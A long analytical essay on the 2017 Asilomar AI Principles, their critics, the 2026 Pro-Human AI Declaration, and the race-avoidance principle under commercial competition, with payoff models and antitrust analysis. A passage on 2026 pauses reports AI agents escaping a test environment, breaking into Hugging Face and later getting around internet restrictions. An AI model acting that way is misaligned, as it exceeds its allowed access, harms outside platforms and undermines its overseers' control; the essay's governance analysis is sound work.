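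Principles 12 and 13 are about personal data. Under principle 12, people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate. As Blue and Hogan point out, this leaves out data that others collect about them. Guruduth Banavar, then IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing and one of the principle's best-known supporters, seems to have wanted it to go further. He was concerned about the "persona" that AI builds from someone's traits and emotions, and he wanted people to control how it does so. Such a persona consists largely of inferences, which the person never typed in or uploaded. Under principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail people's "real or perceived liberty". The word "perceived" widens the principle considerably, since it also covers people who only believe that someone is watching them.

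Principles 14 and 15 are about sharing the benefits and wealth that AI creates. Principle 16 is that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". "Humans" could mean the person a decision affects, the employee who uses the system or the company that bought it. For example, an airline that automates its complaints desk has chosen to delegate decisions, even if its passengers had no say.

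Under Principle 17, the power of people who control very advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert" the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends. The danger is that someone could use an obedient system to rig an election, for example, and better alignment would not help. Principle 18, the last in the group, is about an arms race in autonomous weapons.

### Longer-term issues: principles 19 to 23

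The last five principles were the most unusual to a mainstream audience in 2017. Principle 19 is a warning against assuming upper limits on AI's capabilities, and principle 20 is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life and should be planned for accordingly. Principle 21 is about catastrophic and existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or future), and principle 22 is about systems that improve or copy themselves. Principle 23 is that superintelligence should be developed only for the common good.

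The guests disagreed about these subjects. Siskind noted that many of the prominent researchers present were publicly sceptical about superintelligence, and the workshop had included a panel on whether self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. The last two principles could still reach 90 per cent agreement because they are conditional. Someone who thinks self-improving AI will never exist can still agree that it would need strict controls if it did.

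### "Must", "should" and the missing subject

Nineteen of the 23 principles use the word "should". Principles 13, 21 and 22, which concern personal liberty, catastrophic risk and self-improving systems, use the stronger "must". Principle 9 uses neither word because it describes designers and builders.

In all three cases, another word in the sentence softens the "must". Under principle 13, companies may curtail liberty as long as they don't do so "unreasonably". Precautions under principle 21 have to be "commensurate" with the expected impact of a risk, so anyone who expects a small impact can take small precautions. Principle 22 requires "strict" controls but gives no standard of strictness. Other principles have similar qualifiers, such as "satisfactory" in principle 8 and "as many people as possible" in principle 14. A general statement needs some words like these, but nobody has the job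 of deciding what they mean in a particular case.

Most of the principles also leave out who should act. Their grammatical subjects include "investments in AI", "AI systems", "risks" and "superintelligence". The clearest references to the companies are in principle 5, which is addressed to "teams developing AI systems", and principle 9, which is addressed to designers and builders. The subject of principle 16 is "humans", and that of principle 19 is "we". Principle 12 names the people who should have a right, but not who must respect it.

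None of the 23 principles contains a test or a date. A binding version of principle 7, for example, might require the operator of an AI system to keep its records for five years and to explain any serious accident to a named regulator within 30 days. An inspector could check compliance with those requirements, but to check compliance with principle 7 as written, the inspector would first have to decide who had to make an explanation possible and how good it had to be.

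### Who signed

The institute opened the list for public signature online after the conference, and CSER reported over 1,500 signatures by 31 January 2017. Only about 150 people had attended, so at least nine in ten signers had taken no part in the final survey and could only sign the finished list or not.

By August 2018, 1,273 AI and robotics researchers and 2,541 other people had signed the principles, a total of 3,814. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) gives 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, a total of 5,720. The institute's page showed the same total more than two years later, so signing seems to have almost stopped by 2023. The researchers' share fell slightly, from 33 per cent in 2018 to 31 per cent in 2023.

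The prominent signers from industry included research leaders at DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM and OpenAI, as well as Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. They all signed as individuals, so the support of Banavar of IBM for the privacy principle, for example, did not oblige the company to change how it handled data.

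## Criticism of the principles as a governance document

Critics have objected to who wrote the Asilomar principles, how vague they are, how much weight they give to distant risks and what they leave out. The first objections appeared on 1 February 2017, less than a month after the conference. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a second, much stricter list, which it drew up without the AI companies.

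### Who wrote the principles

Stilgoe and Maynard (2017), two academics writing in The Guardian, called the principles good but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", so agreeable that nobody would oppose them. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, they wanted the public to debate AI instead of being handed the conclusions of an expert meeting.

The choice of Asilomar invited a comparison with the biologists who met there in 1975. In *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, Stilgoe recalled that US senator Ted Kennedy found the biologists' efforts commendable but inadequate, complaining that they were "making public policy. And they were making it in private." The biologists had set the agenda for a meeting about rules that they themselves would have to follow. In Stilgoe's view, the AI meeting repeated some of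 these mistakes and produced "weak and speculative principles".

Blue and Hogan think the second Asilomar was worse than the first. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, whereas people and institutions with a financial interest in AI coordinated the 2017 meeting. Paul Berg, the biochemist who organised the original, warned in 2008 that the Asilomar model depends on scientists from public institutions acting early, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Many of the 1975 organisers had also met again in 2000, with philosophers, historians and lawyers. They agreed that the model, which the Future of Life Institute later adopted, no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had given scientists conflicts of interest.

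The charge that industry controlled the 2017 conference is only partly true. No AI company sponsored it, but company staff attended and sat on the organising committee, which gave industry a say in the agenda.

The Future of Life Institute could answer that it continued the discussion after the conference. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* invited anyone to comment on 14 articles and linked to interviews with 15 researchers. In November 2017 the institute also interviewed both Guardian critics for its podcast episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*. Stilgoe conceded that the meeting was more inclusive than its predecessor, whose 140 scientists were mostly molecular biologists.

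These steps let more people discuss the principles but not help write them, since the comments came after the vote. The rules for commenting also favoured academics. The institute would not accept posts that failed to address a topic "in a scientific and rational manner". That rule is reasonable in a seminar, but it could exclude people who object on religious grounds or want to describe how an automated decision affected their family.

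The objection about representation remains valid, but its importance depends on how people use the principles. A private group is free to publish its hopes for AI, but its membership becomes a public concern once legislators endorse the principles, as California's did in 2018.

### Vague terms and conflicting principles

Principles 10 and 11 require AI to conform to human values, but Hibbard asked whose values count. People have conflicting interests and disagree about abstract values, and he found no method in the list for balancing them. He made the same point about principle 17, which calls for respecting the processes that keep a society healthy, because people disagree about what a healthy society is. Somebody has to settle these questions when building a system, and Hibbard expected that "technology elites" would do so and the public would have to trust them.

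Two principles can also conflict even when everyone agrees what each one means. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which heart patients can go home, and it discharges a man who dies that night. Under principle 7, it should be possible to find out why. The engineers suspect that misleading readings from other patients' home monitors taught the system a false pattern, and they need those readings to check. But several of those patients have asked the hospital to delete their data, and under principle 12 people have the right to control the data they generate. If the hospital complies, nobody might ever learn why the man died, but keeping the readings would override the patients' wishes. The principles do not rank one claim above the other. A statute could settle the matter in a sentence, for example by letting hospitals keep such data for five years for accident investigations only.

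Some of the complaints about wording are weaker. Blue and Hogan call the first principle illogical because something undirected can be beneficial and something controlled can be harmful. That is true, but the principle concerns the goal of research. "Undirected intelligence" most plausibly means capability that researchers pursue without regard to its use, which the signers of the 2015 letter had also complained about. Blue and Hogan raise a better question about principle 3 when they ask what makes an exchange between researchers and policy-makers "healthy", and they doubt that policy-makers should be in harmony with an industry they may have to regulate.

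Blue and Hogan also report a harsher view, that technology companies back ethical principles to avoid regulation and public scrutiny. There is little direct support for this in the record of the Asilomar conference. One session was about updating laws and treaties to keep pace with AI, although Blue and Hogan describe the programme as partly about ways to circumvent regulation. The principles' vagueness would still suit a company with that motive, since its managers could endorse all 23 and change nothing.

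In defence of the list, general statements can be a useful first stage if an institution with money or authority then writes the details. In 1975 the biologists recommended safeguards for containing the organisms they created, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these into guidelines for the work it funded. But the biologists' recommendations were more specific than the AI principles. An engineer can work out what to build from an instruction to contain an organism, but not from an instruction to "align with human values". The critics are largely right on this objection, although they sometimes expect a list of aspirations to function as a law.

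### Distant risks and present harms

Dan Weld, who signed the principles, worried that the nineteenth, on AI's upper limits, would distract people from nearer problems, such as the need for guaranteed health care, education and a basic income as jobs disappear. In the Future of Life Institute's published interviews, Roman Yampolskiy defended the same principle with a comparison to cryptography. He thought that if researchers prepare for the worst case and turn out to be wrong, no harm is done.

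That last step assumes that preparation takes almost no resources. In cryptography this is often nearly true, because using a longer key takes a computer only slightly more time. In AI, the same researchers and grants could go either to controlling superintelligence or to studying how automation affects wages, which is the trade-off Weld had in mind. Yampolskiy's reasoning justifies some work on the worst case, but not any particular share of the budget.

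AI safety probably drew few researchers away from other fields in the early years, since *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers were still rare in 2020. Its effect on public attention, which is Blue and Hogan's main concern, is harder to measure. They see the principles as a vehicle for longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. In their account, talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the inequality, surveillance, racism, sexism and environmental damage that automated systems already cause, and from the companies that profit. They add that gene-splicing was new in the 1970s and its dangers still hypothetical, whereas AI was already in wide use in 2017.

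The text supports Blue and Hogan less than they suggest. Only five of the 23 principles are in the group on longer-term issues, and the first day of talks was mainly about the economy. The principles also do not assume that superintelligence will arrive, since the one that mentions it concerns how people should develop it if they ever do. The complaint also relies partly on hindsight. Blue and Hogan say that researchers and journalists have documented the present harms well, but six of the eight works they cite for this date from 2017 or later, so the organisers could not have drawn on them.

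Participants at the conference did know that software already affected people's lives. Siskind's example of a computer denying a prisoner parole came from discussions there. Some signers would also have rejected the choice between present and future concerns. Yoshua Bengio argued in his interview with the institute that inequality makes misuse of AI more likely, and so considered a fairer distribution of AI's benefits "very central to the safety question". Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor, expected profound changes well before AI counted as "advanced".

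The criticism is therefore stronger when applied to the organisers' choice of present harms than to the number of principles about the future. The other eighteen principles could have covered discrimination, for instance, but none does.

### What the principles left out

Other organisations soon wrote their own lists. Blue and Hogan, citing a 2020 survey by Fjeld and colleagues, say that the Asilomar principles were among the first for a general audience and helped to set the agenda for later ones. In a 2023 review of 47 sets of AI ethics guidelines, also cited by Blue and Hogan, Attard-Frost and colleagues named fairness, accountability and transparency as important principles and found that business norms of competition and secrecy undermine these principles in practice.

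The Asilomar list is weak on fairness because it has no principle on discrimination by AI systems. It comes closest in a sample research question about making legal systems fairer, but that question does not cover cases such as recruitment software that marks down women. Principles 14 and 15, on sharing AI's benefits, do not fill the gap, because a country could spread the wealth from AI widely and still let banks use biased software. Blue and Hogan connect this omission with the guest list, naming several well-known critics of AI who neither attended nor signed, among them Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. The link is plausible, but without a record of rejected drafts nobody can tell whether a principle on discrimination was ever proposed.

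The list covers accountability mainly as a moral responsibility of designers and builders, and transparency only after a system has caused harm or when it takes part in a judicial decision. Hibbard considered this coverage of transparency much too narrow. He expected advanced AI to influence people in ways too subtle for them to notice, so they would never know there was harm to investigate. His example was free internet services that earn money from persuasive messages. If children one day learn to talk by talking to machines, and the owners of those machines sell influence over opinion, whole communities might start to think alike without knowing why. He therefore wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, and he refused to sign the principles because they did not require this.

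Hibbard anticipated the objection that publishing the means would help criminals and hostile states. He answered that respectable firms also hide misconduct in secret software, as Volkswagen did to cheat emissions tests. He also quoted Andrew Ng of Baidu, who said that data, not algorithms, kept competitors out, so a published algorithm would give little away. He added that anyone who built a dangerous system in secret would need so many processors and so much electricity that governments could detect it.

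His case for disclosing purposes is stronger than his case for disclosing means. Revealing that a chatbot earns commission on the products it recommends does not help anyone copy the chatbot. The case for disclosing means depends on how much a company has to reveal. A finished model contains what it learned from its data, so someone who steals the model does not need to collect the data again.

The list stood out for including superintelligence, self-improving systems and catastrophic risk. Blue and Hogan criticize it for this, while the institute regards such risks as the main reason for its work. They disagree about how likely the risks are, and better drafting would not have resolved that.

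### The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a new set of principles. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge, in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that they included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and supporters of President Trump. The institute had invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She said corporate interests would eventually dominate events on AI and society because of the companies' size and funding.

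Javorsky was speaking about such events in general and did not name Asilomar. Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's president, told Nguyen that the declaration was not an attempt to redo the Asilomar principles. He described it as a response to a darker situation, in which former colleagues ran large corporations and were racing each other to build AI as capable as people. Even so, the institute had come to agree with much of what its critics said about including companies in such events.

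The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* appeared on 4 March 2026 and contains 33 principles. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, a news story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, put the number at 34. The extra one may come from the institute's web page for the New Orleans meeting, which lists a principle on honesty about AI's capabilities twice.

| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
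|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions | Humans should choose how and whether to do so | Nearly the same sentence, after "Humanity must remain in control" |
| Explaining harm | It should be possible to find out why a system caused harm | The same, and also who is responsible |
| Personal data | A right to access, manage and control the data one generates | Rights to access, correct and delete personal data, including inferences from it |
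| Liberty | The use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail it | AI must not curtail it |
| Superintelligence | Development only for the common good | Prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Responsibility of developers | Moral | Legal, with criminal penalties for some executives |

The new text is much stricter. The word "must" appears in 15 of its 33 principles, compared with three of the original 23, and six of the new principles have companies or developers as their grammatical subject. Several changes address earlier criticisms. For example, Blue and Hogan had objected that the original principle 12 left out data that others collect about people, and the new principle on data includes what companies infer from it. Some wording is as loose as before, such as the demand that AI be free from "perverse private or authoritarian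 interests". Signers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, according to the version that the Future of Life Institute dated 26–28 January.

The declaration had broad support in the room despite its strict wording. According to Nguyen, even the least popular position won the approval of 94 per cent of those present, a higher minimum than at Asilomar. The guest list probably explains this. Nobody in New Orleans ran a company that would have to stop developing superintelligence or was an executive who might face prosecution. Some of the guests at Asilomar worked for companies that would have faced such restrictions, and a demand of this kind would have had difficulty reaching 90 per cent there. Leaving out the industry therefore made a clearer text possible, but the agreement is no evidence of what the companies would accept.

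The method was otherwise much like that of 2017. The institute again chose the guests, who according to Nguyen did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The meeting's rules barred them from revealing who had said what. Kennedy's complaint about making policy in private applies at least as well to this meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), the coalition wrote the text over several workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify it.

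The institute later surveyed the public, which it had not done for the Asilomar principles before publishing them. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports a poll of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February. When asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred human control with strong oversight and 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Javorsky saw the poll as a check on whether the people in the room were representative. That check was fairly easy to pass, because "humans in charge" is attractive wording and the question omitted drawbacks such as slower medical research.

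By the autumn the declaration's page listed 908 individual signers and 313 organisations. One of the names is Mustafa Suleyman, presumably the DeepMind co-founder who had attended Asilomar, so the Future of Life Institute evidently kept industry out of the drafting but let people from industry sign. The institute has since held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which it says drew more than 650 people.

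The 33 principles, written by a broader group, were also incomplete. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American federation of trade unions, signed them but published a supplement because it wanted work at the centre of the debate. It asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI, and warned against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable. None of the 33 principles is specifically about discrimination by race or sex, which Blue and Hogan had found missing from the 2017 text.

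## The race-avoidance principle under commercial competition

The fifth Asilomar principle, "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The Future of Life Institute treats it separately from principle 18, which is about weapons.

### What the principle covers

The principle's heading is broader than its text, which covers only safety standards, such as the tests a model must pass before release. Rival teams should uphold these standards together, so a company that tests carefully but keeps its methods to itself has only partly followed the principle. The principle doesn't require anyone to work more slowly, share models or give up a commercial lead. Two companies could agree on a test for whether a model can break into computer systems, run it before every release, and compete freely on everything else.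 OpenAI later used "cooperate" in the same sense, to describe developers who take proper precautions while still competing.

The principle assumes that safety standards exist, but it doesn't specify who should write them or how strict they should be. If every company adopted the same weak test, none would be cutting corners on safety standards.

People doubted from the start that companies would comply with the principle. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quoted Elon Musk's view that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. Susan Craw, an AI professor, supported the principle but expected it to be hard to enforce unless people accepted it. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought researchers would first have to develop a shared culture.

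### Why a bare promise is unstable

Suppose two equally good teams compete for a prize of 100. If both test their products fully, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one team skips the tests, it wins the prize, but its product has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs each team 100. The team that skipped expects 100 − 20 = 80, and the careful team expects −20. If both skip, each has an even chance of the prize and faces the same risk of an accident, so each expects 50 − 20 = 30.

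| Expected result (A, B) | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50, 50 | −20, 80 |
| A skips | 80, −20 | 30, 30 |

Each team does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other team does. It gets 80 instead of 50 if the other team tests, and 30 instead of −20 if the other team skips. Both teams therefore skip and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test does not change any of the payoffs in the table.

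The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety is "really just an act of selfishness". The example suggests a second motive, since a team that expects its rival to skip testing will lose by doing its own and won't prevent the accident either. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a third motive, which is that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

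A penalty for skipping tests, such as a fine or a lost contract, can change the outcome. If the penalty is below 30, skipping is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 30 and 50, a team does best to test if its rival tests and to skip if its rival skips. Once both teams are testing, neither has a reason to stop, but nothing ensures that they start. With a penalty of 40, for example, a team should test only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Above 50, testing is best whatever the rival does.

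Deterrence depends on the penalty a team expects, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch half of all skipped tests, the fine has to be more than 100 for the expected penalty to exceed 50.

Fear of a worse accident has a more limited effect. If each team lost more than 250 in the accident, skipping would no longer be the better choice against a careful rival, even without a penalty. Skipping would still be better by 50 against a careless rival, because the careful team would suffer from the accident anyway. Two companies that feared such an accident might therefore be willing to stop together but not alone, and several companies took roughly this position in 2026.

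*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation more likely for the same problem. The first is trust. The other four correspond to differences in the table: a large gain if both teams test, a small loss for a team that tests alone, a small advantage for a team that skips alone, and a large loss if both skip.

### An earlier model of the race

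Three Oxford researchers had published a more general model before the Asilomar conference, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

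In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/µ. But its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if µ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions.

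With two teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The Oxford model is more hopeful than the two-team example, where a team always gains by skipping safety precautions. In the Oxford model, teams can choose full safety without any agreement if cutting corners gains them little or they don't greatly mind who wins. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, starting joint projects and merging teams. Merging teams would be hard for large companies, because competition authorities exist partly to stop such mergers.

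Their least expected result was that more information can make disaster more likely. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if the teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, it picks a safety level of 0.2 and so runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

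This is a problem for companies that want to cooperate by comparing test results, because a test for dangerous abilities also reveals how advanced a rival's system is. But the model does not cover inspectors who check precautions and keep capabilities confidential. It also describes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release competing systems every few months and can respond to a rival's carelessness the next time.

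### Competition from 2022 to early 2026

EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* describes how Google responded to OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 by declaring a "code red" and rushing out its own chatbot, Bard. It overstates the case by treating this as evidence that norms of cooperation collapse under competition. Google's haste shows that it felt the pressure, but a breach of principle 5 would require evidence that it skipped safety tests it would otherwise have run. Google also could not have departed from a common industry standard for releasing chatbots, because none existed.

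In July 2023, four months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause that did not happen, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. The Forum comes closest to the cooperation that principle 5 describes. It can help companies trust one another, but membership is voluntary and the Forum cannot fine a member that skips a test.

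In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

There is a case for such a clause. In the two-team example, a team that skips testing while its rival tests expects 80, but if the rival responds at once by skipping too, it expects only 30, less than the 50 from testing. A credible threat to respond could therefore keep both teams careful. But the threat works only on a competitor that notices it and cares. If one company is reckless regardless, the clause lets its behaviour lower the standard at OpenAI, and similar clauses elsewhere would spread the effect.

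Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made safety a large part of its public identity, so the change is strong evidence that a promise by one company is hard to keep under competition. Principle 5 is about cutting corners on safety and does not require anybody to pause, so the change isn't quite a breach of it.

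Other companies did not fill the gap. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) described a report by the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns for strict rules, but it left the grading to seven outside reviewers, who assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Companies scored worst on existential safety, which includes measures against losing control of AI. Four of the nine, including xAI and DeepSeek, had not answered the institute's survey.

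### The letter, the essay and the pauses of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. It also wanted any agreement to settle in advance what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge.

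Staff at several companies made a related appeal on 28 July in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user's copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signers that day, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who now works at Google, also signed. She had complained about press coverage of the 2015 letter.

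The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, as *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted only the possibility of a pause. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the letter was not a revolt by employees.

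In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

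Embedded evaluators address the weakness Craw identified in 2017 by making cheating easier to detect. They cannot punish it, but a company that trusts their reports has less reason to fear that its rivals are secretly skipping tests. Principle 5 calls for common safety standards, but limits on the rate of progress go beyond it. Amodei traced the idea of slowing AI to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. He thought slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

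Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). They and Amodei had attended the Asilomar conference. Altman's endorsement was more valuable than Musk's because it committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

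Critics distrusted Anthropic because of its commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would protect established companies from newcomers. It also reported that Anthropic had since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much income at stake might hesitate to report embarrassing findings.

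Companies did pause some of their work without an agreement. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to the training of models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions.

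These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the two-team example, in which no company ever slows down alone. One explanation comes from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who argued, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, that companies have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. But most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so customers had no chance to reject it. The pauses were also brief and came after things had gone wrong. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run.

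### Antitrust limits on cooperation

American companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they treat some kinds as illegal without this weighing, including agreements to restrict output. A joint pause could look very much like such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

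Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to a pause. A company that decides alone to pause is fairly safe, because there is no agreement. The risk is greater if each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose test results can halt work at several companies, and greatest if the companies sign a formal pact. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement.

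An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could reply that the risks of AI are far larger and fall mostly on outsiders. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause for that reason, but a company that joined one would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

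Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to the cooperation on safety standards that principle 5 describes. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, invited AI companies to discuss specific concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a 2014 official statement on cybersecurity as a model. That statement generally allows competitors to share technical details of threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies therefore have little basis for blaming antitrust law if they fail to share safety tests.

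Cooperation on standards can still go wrong. Clubic recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could do something similar by treating a shared minimum for safety testing as a maximum.

Companies had asked for more legal certainty before the summer of 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination are lawful. In his September essay, Amodei raised the possibility of a waiver. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The title refers to a remark by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,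 who suspected established companies of trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Altman, unlike Amodei, said that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work.

By then the companies faced a lawsuit, which ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots alleged that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and dated the coordination to the July letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs accepted that AI development needed to slow for safety's sake but objected to private companies arranging it among themselves. Their claim of an agreement is only an allegation, and a letter in which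 employees ask the government for help is weak evidence for it. The lawsuit may still make company lawyers more nervous about the next letter.

### Whether the principle failed

One reading of these events is that principle 5 failed. Its supporters included people who ran AI companies, and those companies went on to race one another. Later cooperation was voluntary and had no penalties attached. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival lacked them, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. In 2026, nine years after the Asilomar conference, Amodei said that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up.

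The other reading is that the principle correctly named a problem that companies cannot solve without outside enforcement. The Future of Life Institute had come to hold this view by 2023. In *UK AI Safety Summit*, its recommendations to the governments meeting in Britain that November, the institute called for "hard law" because experience had shown that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Amodei now holds a similar position. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he describes regulating all American frontier companies as the most effective method of pacing, since it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

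The second reading fits the evidence better, although it overstates the merits of the 2017 text. The principle leaves cooperation to the teams and does not mention regulators or penalties. It correctly identified the danger of corner-cutting, but voluntary cooperation was too weak a remedy for companies with billions of dollars at stake.

A law could supply the missing penalty. Felstead explains that it would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that stop work under legal orders are not conspiring. In the autumn of 2026 such a law still looked distant. President Trump rejected a slowdown and called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In late September he and several technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust*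 (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special legal protection. Amodei published an outline for legislation at the end of that month.

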